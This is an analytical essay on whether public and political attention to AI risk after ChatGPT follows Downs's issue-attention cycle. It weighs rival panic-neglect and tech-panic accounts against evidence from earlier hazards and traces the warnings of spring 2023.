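# Whether attention to AI risk since ChatGPT follows the issue-attention cycle

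## What the issue-attention cycle and its rivals predict

The issue-attention cycle is a theory of why public problems suddenly become prominent, hold attention for a short time and then fade from view while still largely unsolved. The American economist Anthony Downs proposed it in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on the sudden public interest in pollution. Attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also rose sharply in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That surge may have begun a cycle like the one Downs described, or AI risk, which ranges from lost jobs and disinformation to human extinction, may hold attention in some other way.

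Two other accounts describe a rise and fall in attention. Specialists in pandemic policy describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend during an outbreak and stop once it is over. Critics of technology regulation describe tech panics, waves of fear about a new invention that subside because the fear was exaggerated. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro 2023) applied the idea of tech panics to AI in May 2023, when more than 25,000 people had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. All three accounts predict that attention will fall after a peak, so a fall alone can't show which is right. They differ on why attention falls and what happens next.

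### The five stages

Downs held that public perception of a crisis follows real conditions only loosely. He noted that attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. He attributed these shifts in attitude to a sequence of five stages, which vary in length from issue to issue but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples, and observed that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest. That observation does not fit AI risk well, because many of the dangers lie in the future and grow as AI systems become more capable, so conditions may get worse after the public discovers them.

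A dramatic series of events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, usually brings on the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are alarmed by the problem but also confident that society can solve it, or at least do something effective about it, within a fairly short time. Downs traced this confidence partly to pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution, and partly to a habit of treating obstacles as external to the structure of society, so that enough effort could remove them without reordering society. If AI risk followed the cycle, people in 2023 should have expressed confidence about solutions as well as fear.

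In the third stage, that confidence fades as people gradually realise that significant progress would take both money and sacrifices by large groups. Sacrifices are needed because the arrangements that produce the problem also benefit people, often millions of them. Downs gave the example of growing car use, which causes congestion and smog but also gives mobility to the millions who keep buying cars. Sometimes a technical fix can remove the harm with no sacrifice except money, and Downs wrote that Americans at first assume nearly every problem has such a fix. For AI, such a fix would be a method that made systems safe without delaying them or making them less useful.

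*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) notes that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. Costs often become apparent only once a legislature has passed a law and officials have tried to carry it out. By then, public interest has already produced agencies and programmes, which do not disappear when the public becomes discouraged. If people realise the costs before the government acts, there may be few such institutions. An AI bill that fails in the legislature and an AI agency that loses its budget would both belong to stage three, but the failed bill may leave no institution behind.

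The third stage passes almost imperceptibly into the fourth, in which intense interest gradually declines. Downs wrote that some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the problem and suppress thoughts of it, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and its novelty gives it a stronger claim on attention.

The post-problem stage follows, a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals. It differs from the pre-problem stage because the institutions, programmes and policies created in the second stage almost always persist. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty in the 1960s, still existed when Downs wrote. Many of its programmes had had significant success, although poverty had faded as a central issue and funding was far below what a decisive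 reduction would have needed. A once-prominent problem may also regain public interest from time to time, or parts of it may become attached to another problem that now dominates public attention. Downs therefore expected problems that had gone through the cycle to receive, on average, more attention, effort and concern than problems the public had yet to discover.

Downs expected interest in an issue to return sporadically after it faded, and he did not say how large these returns could be. This makes his theory harder to test, because renewed interest in AI risk after a quiet period would be compatible with it. But a return that exceeded the first peak and then lasted would be much harder to reconcile with what he called "a twilight realm of lesser attention".

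### Which problems go through the cycle, and whether AI risk is one

Downs was inconsistent about how widely the cycle applies. Peters and Hogwood noticed that he attributed it to "most key domestic problems" on one page and wrote a few pages later that not all major social problems go through it. He said the problems that do go through it generally meet three conditions "to some degree", so a poor fit on one condition weakens the case for a cycle without ruling it out.

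One condition is that most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does. Downs had in mind problems that afflict millions, though usually less than 15 per cent of the population. The rest are not reminded of the problem by their own suffering. AI risk easily met this condition in 2023, because few people had yet been harmed by the new systems. The artists who protested that image generators would devalue their work were one such small minority.

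The feared harms, however, could reach a majority. Human extinction would affect everyone, and job losses might affect most people. Grady and Castro cite an OpenAI estimate that around 80 per cent of the US workforce could have at least 10 per cent of their work tasks affected. They cite it to correct a news headline that had turned the estimate into 80 per cent of jobs, and they are right that having some tasks affected is very different from losing a job. Still, the workforce is about half of the US population, so if half of those workers came to feel worse off, they would exceed Downs's 15 per cent. His condition holds for AI risk only as long as the harms affect few people or lie in the future.

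Downs also required that the suffering come from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. His example was the rule against spending motor-fuel tax on public transport, which benefited car owners and the highway lobby but harmed the urban poor. AI seems to benefit both kinds of group. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to Grady and Castro, and the companies that build such systems have an obvious interest in continuing.

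Yet the sacrifice is less direct than it was with cars. A driver who wants less smog has to drive less or pay more, but someone who worries about far more capable AI can keep using today's chatbot at work while supporting limits on the next system. Gabrielle Simonpoli, in a study guide to Downs for students at the London School of Economics, also points out that when the public can hold a small group responsible, as with fossil fuel companies and climate change, people can press for change without antagonising most of society. A handful of AI developers could fill that role. For AI, the powerful minority is therefore the more certain half of the condition, and the third stage should appear more as organised opposition from industry than as ordinary users' reluctance to give something up.

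The remaining condition for a problem to go through the cycle is that it has no intrinsically exciting qualities or has lost them. When television showed riots every night, the public was interested in their causes, but that interest dropped sharply once the riots stopped or the networks reported them less. Simonpoli quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment", so a problem has to compete with everything else people might watch or read.

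This is the condition that AI risk is least likely to meet. Vivid stories appeared in 2022 and 2023 about chatbots that said they wanted to be alive and a Google engineer who called one sentient, and developers keep releasing systems that do things earlier ones could not. If new capabilities keep producing dramatic stories, one of Downs's reasons for the decline in attention is missing. But a new model can also fill the news for a week as an exciting tool or investment and crowd out discussion of its risks.

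Danny Hayes, a political scientist whose explanation of the cycle appears in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), argued that reporters leave a story unless new events keep drawing them back, and that they struggle to build a compelling narrative around consensus. There was considerable consensus in the politics of AI in 2023. The Harvard Kennedy School remarked at the time that a congressional hearing with industry leaders had suggested openness to regulation. By Hayes's reasoning, such agreement should shorten coverage and a later quarrel should prolong it, whatever happens to the underlying risk.

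The other observation comes from *AIDS in the 1980s*, in which Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) asked how a problem can remain important in the mass media for years and complained that existing theories mainly described the first brief burst of coverage. The same complaint applies to Downs's five stages, which explain in detail how attention declines but not how it is sustained. In the last part of his essay, however, Downs argued that the environment might hold the public's attention longer than other issues because pollution is visible, threatens nearly everyone and can be blamed on a small group of "villains". AI risk could also threaten nearly everyone and can be blamed on a handful of developers, but its gravest dangers are not visible in the way that smog is.

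### Panic and neglect

The pandemic version of the cycle is about government budgets. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up an expert panel, the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, to work out how countries could pay for preparedness. The panel's report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), defined the pattern as throwing money at a serious outbreak and then neglecting to fund preparedness "when the news headlines move on". The World Bank used the report's finding as the title of its announcement, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

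The reasons for neglect are different from Downs's reasons for decline. People forget the last outbreak and become complacent. Health ministries have more immediate and visible goals, and successful prevention produces no visible result. Peter Sands, who chaired the group, wrote on a World Bank blog that money to respond to an outbreak is always easier to find than money to stop one. People don't turn away because the solution has proved too expensive, since the group estimates that preparedness would cost less than $1 per person per year in countries with a reasonably sound health system, while a pandemic could cost more than 1 per cent of world output.

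Panics leave institutions behind. The Ebola outbreak led to a health emergencies programme at the World Health Organization, a coalition to develop vaccines and an insurance scheme for poor countries. The group worried that such bodies and plans would go without steady funding until the next outbreak. It added that governments with direct experience of an epidemic don't need to be convinced that preparation matters.

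Applying the panic-neglect account to AI requires an equivalent of the outbreak. The 2023 surge in attention followed a popular product and a series of warnings, with no preceding disaster on the scale of Ebola, which makes it an unusual panic. The account offers more on what should happen later. Attention and money should stay low as long as nothing visibly goes wrong, however capable the systems become, and should return abruptly after a visible incident.

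### Tech panic

Grady and Castro wrote their paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It recommends that policymakers hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request), so their account of the cycle is also an argument against acting at its peak. They call people who raise the alarm "alarmists".

The tech panic model has four stages. In Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fear is low. Critics then raise the alarm, and in Rising Panic, journalists, threatened industries and politicians spread it until only the most outrageous claims attract notice. Deflating Fears begins when the public adopts the technology and finds that the predicted harms haven't happened. By Moving On, the technology is ordinary and the critics have turned to the next invention. In this model, people stop worrying because they have become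 familiar with the technology by using it.

Recorded music is one of Grady and Castro's cases. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that mechanical music would degrade musical skill, and by the 1920s newspapers were blaming jazz for suicide and murder. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings. By then the public had embraced records, and one poll found that 73 per cent of Americans favoured legal action against the union, which gave up the ban in exchange for royalties. Fear returned in the 1970s with disco and electronic instruments. Grady and Castro generalise from this that innovations reliably revive similar panics, but they expect the later panics to be smaller because the public is by then "less easily fooled".

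"Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution" placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage in May 2023, before the peak. This implies a forecast that panic would rise further and then fall, but gives no dates. The panic over recorded sound lasted more than thirty years, so neither a quick fall nor a slow one would contradict this forecast.

The choice of cases is a weakness. Critics of books, records and films turned out to be mostly wrong, and a collection of exaggerated fears cannot show how often fears of new technology are exaggerated. The comparison also does not establish that AI belongs with these technologies. Grady and Castro defend that step with claims about AI itself, for instance that a chatbot only parrots what people have already written, so their argument depends on whether those claims are accurate. They do accept that some concerns are real, including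 deepfakes, new cybersecurity threats and intellectual property questions.

### Salience, concern, frame and government activity

"Attention" covers several things that can move in different directions, and the accounts come apart only when one measures them separately.

Salience is an issue's rank among all the things people might care about. It is relative because people have limited time and mental bandwidth, as the political science site Good Authority explains. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the issue itself. A person can be concerned about an issue that has little salience for them. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in a commentary on Downs, give the example of someone who believes that humans are causing harmful global warming but spends little time thinking or talking about it.

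Attention to a threat can fall without worry about it falling too. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment to test whether people have a fixed stock of worry, so that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Downs's fourth stage, in which a newer issue displaces an older one, could similarly push AI risk out of the news while leaving people's opinions of it much the same.

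Surveys can blur this distinction. Salience is usually measured by asking an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and answers tend to follow whatever dominates the news, as Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* noted of American polls in the 1970s. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found that few people ever named global warming in answer to the standard question, but that a new version brought out more concern about it. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that replacing "problem" with "issue" produced strikingly similar answers, which mostly reflected how bad people thought conditions were. It concluded that a good measure of an issue's importance did not yet exist. A low place for AI on such a list is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped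 worrying about it, and high worry in answer to a separate question is equally weak evidence that anyone will vote on it.

The attention of the news media and policymakers also matters, not only the public's. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) distinguishes the prominence of issues in news coverage from their salience to the audience and from policymakers' preferences, and the three can differ.

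A frame is the aspect of an issue that a speaker puts first. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) separate the salience of an issue from the way journalists report it and what they emphasise. This distinction is important for AI because coverage of AI can grow while coverage of its dangers shrinks. Competitiveness framing, which treats AI mainly as a contest for economic or strategic advantage, keeps AI prominent but shifts the focus away from its dangers. Downs wrote about domestic problems and did not consider foreign rivals, but his theory can explain this shift if officials come to see falling behind another country as a sacrifice that safety rules would require. The tech panic account explains the same shift as a recognition of AI's benefits. Officials who change the subject would support the tech panic account if they say that the danger was exaggerated, and Downs's theory if they say that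 acting on it requires too great a sacrifice.

Peters and Hogwood measured the last of the four, government activity, by changes in public organisations. They describe three things that can happen to a body created in a surge of interest. In maintenance, it carries on with the same task, sometimes only from inertia. In succession, the government replaces it with one or more new bodies directed at a similar problem or clientele. In termination, the government abolishes it without replacing it. Where a body has survived, a second round of politics differs from the first because the issue already counts as the government's business and the body's staff, and often organised clients, have something to lose.

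The three accounts differ most clearly on concern. In Downs's account, people lose interest in a problem they still believe is real, while in the tech panic account they stop believing in it. The Working Group describes complacency that lasts until the next outbreak. The table lists what each account implies after a peak. Some entries are inferences. The main ones are those on framing, which none of the three accounts discusses as such, and the tech panic entry on institutions, which is based on what Grady and Castro say about the later relaxation of film censorship.

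| After a peak | Issue-attention cycle | Panic-neglect cycle | Tech panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Falls gradually, but stays above its level before the surge | Falls when the headlines move on | Falls as the technology becomes ordinary |
| Concern | Stays above its old level, though people are bored or discouraged | Fades with the memory of the crisis, except among those who lived through it | Falls, because users find the fears exaggerated |
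| Frame | Moves from solutions to costs; parts of the issue attach to other problems | Moves from emergency to more immediate and visible goals | Moves from danger to usefulness |
| Institutions | Almost always persist, with less money than the problem needs | Persist on paper while funding for preparedness lapses | Rules made at the peak come to look misguided and loosen |
| What brings attention back | Sporadic revivals, or a link to whatever problem is now dominant | The next outbreak or visible disaster | A new innovation or a scandal, with a weaker response than before |

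## How attention to earlier hazards rose and fell

Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own impression of the American debate about pollution and did not measure attention. To test the cycle with data, Peters and Hogwood used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to record every change to federal organisations from March 1933 to July 1982. They sorted the 2,071 changes by policy area and by whether the government had created, replaced or abolished a body.

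They counted organisations because changing one usually takes an explicit decision and often a law, whereas a budget can grow simply because more people qualify for a benefit. The method misses some policy changes. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, greatly changed its approach to the environment while its structure stayed much the same. The method can also count reorganisations that move offices without changing their work.

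### Peaks in government activity

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture, commerce and public works peaked in the 1930s with the New Deal, defence in the 1940s, and welfare and transport in the 1960s. Health, energy and justice followed in the 1970s. The environment had the sharpest peak, with no events before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 in the 1970s. Natural resources peaked twice, in the 1930s and the 1970s, and had its fewest events, 9, in the 1950s.

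Succession, the replacement of one body by another, was the most common kind of change. The tables in Peters and Hogwood add up to 973 successions, 786 new bodies and 312 terminations (about 15 per cent of the total). Successions tended to follow bursts of creation. In commerce they made up 38 per cent of events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s, as officials reworked what the New Deal had set up. Governments that create many bodies in a short time make mistakes, and some successions corrected them. Some bodies had outlived their purpose, as certain defence organisations did after the Second World War and the Korean War.

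Peters and Hogwood agreed with Downs that problems keep some of the attention they gain. They reported that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They could make this comparison only for areas where activity peaked in the middle of the period, and the areas they named were defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport.

The 66 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Education should not be on the list, because its peak in the paper's table is the 1970s, the last decade covered, and housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is missing from the list. The decades are also unequal, since the "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" cover twelve and a half. When the counts are divided by the number of years, the result is mixed. Activity after the peak was clearly higher in defence, international affairs and welfare, where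 it roughly doubled from one change a year to two, but it fell in transport from about 2.2 changes a year to 1.8 and in housing from 2.3 to 1.5. Government activity therefore often, but not always, stays above its old level after a peak.

Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked for the most important problem facing the country. The answers covered twelve of their policy areas. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve, and government activity peaked a decade later in four, including the environment. Government activity peaked first only in welfare. This is roughly what one would expect if governments respond to the public, although the match was looser for the creation of new bodies, which peaked before public concern in three areas.

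The polls also have gaps. During much of the Second World War, Gallup asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war", so Peters and Hogwood had to infer that the public ranked defence first. War and the economy also dominated the answers, so people may have cared about other issues without mentioning them.

The larger limitation is that the data are grouped by decade. Downs described issues that stay prominent for a short time, but a count by decade cannot distinguish a two-year burst of activity from activity spread over ten years. It also cannot show whether the government acted before or after the public lost interest if both happened in the same decade. The data therefore show that government activity comes in waves, but they provide much less evidence about whether those waves follow Downs's five stages.

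Peters and Hogwood also concluded that some of these waves begin with outside events, such as wars and energy crises, and others with political priorities. An issue that begins with an outside event need not fade as Downs described, because the event continues to require a response. Public boredom could not have been expected to end attention to the Second World War, for example. Political priorities can change with the president, starting a new round of creation or cuts. Presidents Carter and Reagan, for instance, wanted very different things for natural resources and the environment. On this view, predicting whether attention will last depends on identifying what sustains it.

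Later critics of Downs argue that he overlooked how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, that his five stages are too many, and that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention to an issue. Press coverage of climate change has gone through a series of cycles, but coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier low level.

### Plant biotechnology

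News coverage of genetically modified crops provides a year-by-year record of attention to a technology that was spreading quickly. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) analysed all 767 relevant news and opinion articles they found in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. Coverage first rose slightly, to 26 articles in 1986 and 31 in 1987, just after the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies would regulate the crops without new rules. For most of the 1990s, the two papers together published fewer than 20 articles a year.

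Attention rose again after two events. In 1999 a letter in *Nature* reported that monarch butterflies had died in a laboratory after eating pollen from modified corn. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed because of concern about allergies. Kraft Foods recalled the shells, other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and coverage reached its highest level of the period.

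Nisbet and Huge called this a classic Downsian pattern, but coverage did not track the spread of the crops. The industry grew at an unprecedented rate between 1995 and 1997, yet the two newspapers published only 33 articles on the crops in those three years. By 2000, modified varieties made up 68 per cent of the soy and 69 per cent of the cotton planted in the United States. Scientists and campaigners disagreed about how dangerous the crops were, so it is hard to say whether the hazard grew, but exposure to it certainly did.

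The peak was small. In 2000 the two papers carried 155 articles on plant biotechnology, compared with 324 on the Human Genome Project and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. The StarLink story also broke during a close presidential election and then competed for coverage with the disputed vote count in Florida. Polls suggest the affair had little or no effect on public attention. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, faced estimated losses of $100 million, but federal regulation changed only slightly.

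Nisbet and Huge attribute the low peak to where the decisions were made. Federal agencies handled the crops as a technical matter and involved few people besides scientists and industry. Science and business reporters therefore covered the story, writing mostly about rules and markets. Political and general reporters wrote 12.1 per cent of the articles on the crops from 2000 to 2002, compared with 25 per cent of those on stem cell research in 2001, when that issue became a national argument and the two papers ran nearly 500 articles on it. In Europe, where consumer, labour and environmental groups took part in decisions from early on, the rules became much stricter.

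This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one issue and a few comparisons. Causation could also run partly the other way, since political reporters have little reason to cover an issue that politicians are not fighting over.

The Human Genome Project is a useful comparison because it was a scientific success. Reporters covered it as a race between two teams, and in 2000 the teams agreed to release their results together. By 2004 coverage had fallen from 324 articles a year to 80, although the research continued and many policy questions remained open. Scientific progress did not hold reporters' attention once the race was over, so progress in AI may not hold it either.

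### Climate change

*Political Attention to Environmental Issues* (Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries, 2009) tracks attention to the environment, including climate change, in the Dutch press, the government's plans and the laws it passed. In the newspaper *NRC*, the share of articles about the environment declined from 1990, then jumped by 1.5 percentage points between 2006 and 2007, a large increase given an average of 1.8 per cent over the whole period. Breeman and colleagues attribute the jump to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming. They note that coverage took off only after the film opened in the Netherlands, and that its earlier screenings in the United States and at Cannes had hardly any effect.

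Smaller rises also had local causes. Farmers' protests against manure rules increased coverage in 1995, as did a lawsuit over the country's most polluted street in 2005. The newspaper gave more space to United Nations climate conferences in Bonn and The Hague than to the more ambitious ones in Rio de Janeiro and Kyoto, because a former Dutch minister chaired them.

After the 2007 peak, polls showed public concern about the environment falling by early 2009, when the economy was in recession, even as experts such as the economist Nicholas Stern reported that the problem was becoming more urgent. The hazard kept growing, with the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rising every year from about 384 parts per million in 2007 to about 411 in 2019.

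The recession's effect on opinion is less clear than those polls suggest. Robert Rohrschneider, a University of Kansas political scientist who co-edited a collection of research on the subject, had expected a decline, but he said people were as concerned about ecological issues as they had been in 2000 and 1993 (quoted in Diepenbrock, 2015, *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession*). Both findings can be true, since concern could have peaked in 2007 and then fallen back to its 2000 level. People may also have kept worrying about the environment while giving it less priority than their jobs, which is the distinction Gupta and Jenkins-Smith draw between opinion and attention.

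Legislation on an issue can increase after political attention to it falls. Attention to the environment in the Queen's speech, which sets out the Dutch government's plans each year, peaked around 1989 and stayed low after 2000. But environmental legislation increased in 2004, when the Netherlands accepted an international system for trading emission rights, and again in 2007, when it adopted a series of European directives. Breeman and colleagues found that such laws became a larger part of the country's legislation as politicians talked about the environment less.

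*Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems* (Breeman and Timmermans, 2017) compared government speeches in Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom with the conclusions of European Union summits from 1980 to 2010. Denmark and the Netherlands raised the environment early, and their governments mentioned it less once the EU had taken it up. In Spain and the United Kingdom, which started later, attention rose along with the EU's. By the time attention fell in Danish speeches, European leaders were discussing the environment more than any of the four governments did in their speeches. The Danish speeches alone would therefore have shown the decline expected from the issue-attention cycle and missed the move to the EU. Speeches cover only the few subjects a government wants to be heard discussing, so they may also miss much of what its ministries are doing.

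According to Breeman and Timmermans, public interest in the environment peaked and declined as Downs had predicted, but political attention did not disappear. They suggest that he underestimated the institutions that the first wave of interest had created.

A second global peak came in 2019, when millions of people joined school strikes for the climate. This time a social movement brought attention back, rather than a single disaster or film. The COVID-19 pandemic ended the peak within months, but Sisco and colleagues found that people did not worry any less about climate change.

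### Pandemics

New outbreaks bring back attention to pandemics, and funding along with it. SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 in the few months before health authorities contained it. Governments responded in 2005 by revising the International Health Regulations to require every country to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but they did not create a dedicated fund to pay for this.

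In December 2014, the US Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Some of it was meant to strengthen health systems abroad after the epidemic. In April 2016, with Zika spreading and Congress slow to approve new money, the White House took about $510 million in unspent Ebola funds, set aside for the aftermath of that epidemic, and moved it to the Zika response. The World Bank's working group published its report on panic and neglect a year later.

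COVID-19 was a far larger shock, and it led governments to set up a permanent Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022. The fund began with pledges of about $1.4 billion in total, while the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more in international financing each year. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so ignorance of the danger is unlikely to explain the gap.

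The end of one outbreak doesn't make the next one less likely. The hazard between outbreaks is therefore roughly constant, or rises slowly as people travel more and live closer to animals, while attention to it swings between extremes. This fits the panic-neglect account well. It also fits Peters and Hogwood's cycles that begin with outside events, such as wars, except that people attend to a war until it ends, while preparedness has to be funded between outbreaks.

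### Nuclear war

Fear of nuclear weapons has peaked several times since the 1950s, and the size of the arsenals explains little of the timing. The first peak was about testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and over the following years parents in many countries worried about fallout in milk. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

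Public campaigning then declined sharply. Downs would attribute this to boredom or discouragement, but people also had a good reason to worry less, because the treaty greatly reduced fallout. Similarly, concern about water pollution in American states has fallen where policy improved water quality. The treaty did not make nuclear war less destructive, however. Testing continued underground and the world's stock of warheads kept growing, but the public lost interest in this larger danger after governments had dealt with fallout, which was more visible.

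Attention returned in the early 1980s as relations between the superpowers worsened and NATO prepared to station new American missiles in Western Europe. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. In November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. This time the hazard was growing by most measures. The number of warheads peaked at around 70,000 in 1986. The demonstrations died down as the superpowers began to agree on cuts.

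By 2022 the world had fewer than 13,000 warheads, far fewer than in the 1980s. But fear returned when Russia invaded Ukraine and President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert, and the use of nuclear weapons seemed more likely than it had for decades. In both the 1980s and 2022, attention revived because of a confrontation between governments that people could follow in the news. The steady growth of the arsenals in the 1960s and 1970s had drawn much less notice.

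## From specialist worry to the political surge of 2023

Computer scientists were debating the loss of human control over AI long before ChatGPT. In 2009 a group of them met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether to limit research that might lead to it, and the *New York Times* reported the meeting on its front page. More famous people took up the subject in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked for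 research on making AI robust and beneficial but did not ask for a law or a pause.

These warnings may belong to Downs's pre-problem stage, in which experts are alarmed but the public has not noticed. Or they may have produced a small peak in attention of their own, in which case the surge of 2023 was a revival, and a much larger one than his theory would suggest.

### Before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far the worry had spread in the press. They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked how optimistic it was and which hopes and fears it expressed. The share of articles that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic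 articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the study's last years, and fear for jobs also rose sharply.

This rise is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of the newspaper, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern even when only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. But they found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the change was not limited to one newspaper.

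Fast and Horvitz's data end in 2016, so they cannot show whether coverage peaked and then fell. Government actions suggest that AI risk was still in Downs's first stage, the pre-problem stage. In October 2016, the Obama White House concluded in a report on AI that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Later proposals, such as the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of 2022, dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and the safety of particular uses. Yet in a 2015 poll cited by Fast and Horvitz, one person in three thought the rise of AI threatened humanity. This mix of some public concern and little salience is close to Downs's first stage, although he did not expect so many people to have heard of the problem.

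The institutions that came out of those years were private. Musk gave $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, a technology investor, helped found OpenAI, partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI. Seven years later, before the political surge, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting millions of people try a capable system for themselves. It released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's next open letter is dated eight days later.

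*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Policymakers would create new regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm caused by AI. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

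The 2023 letter went much further than the 2015 letter because it called on companies to pause some of their work. It also had broader appeal, since it raised propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on the neural networks behind these systems. He made the warnings harder to dismiss as the worries of outsiders or rivals. Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, was easier to dismiss as a rival, and he announced his own AI company in July.

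Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The opening remarks warned of what happens "when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). They were a recording of software imitating the voice of the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, reading words that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal then said in his own voice that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

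Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" and proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The other two witnesses were divided on this, according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also wanted a regulator and compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Several senators, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

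The pause letter had asked companies to stop, but they did not. The head of the most prominent company then asked legislators for rules. His proposal was milder than the letter's, because a developer with a licence could continue working.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

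The organisers wanted to make extinction easier to discuss in public. On the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to show how many experts shared that concern. In a post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate.

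The statement proposed no particular measure, which helps to explain why so many could agree on it. The heads of the three labs had not signed the pause letter, but they could sign this and keep training new models. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises its power. It is reasonable to suspect executives of this, but marketing doesn't explain why professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too.

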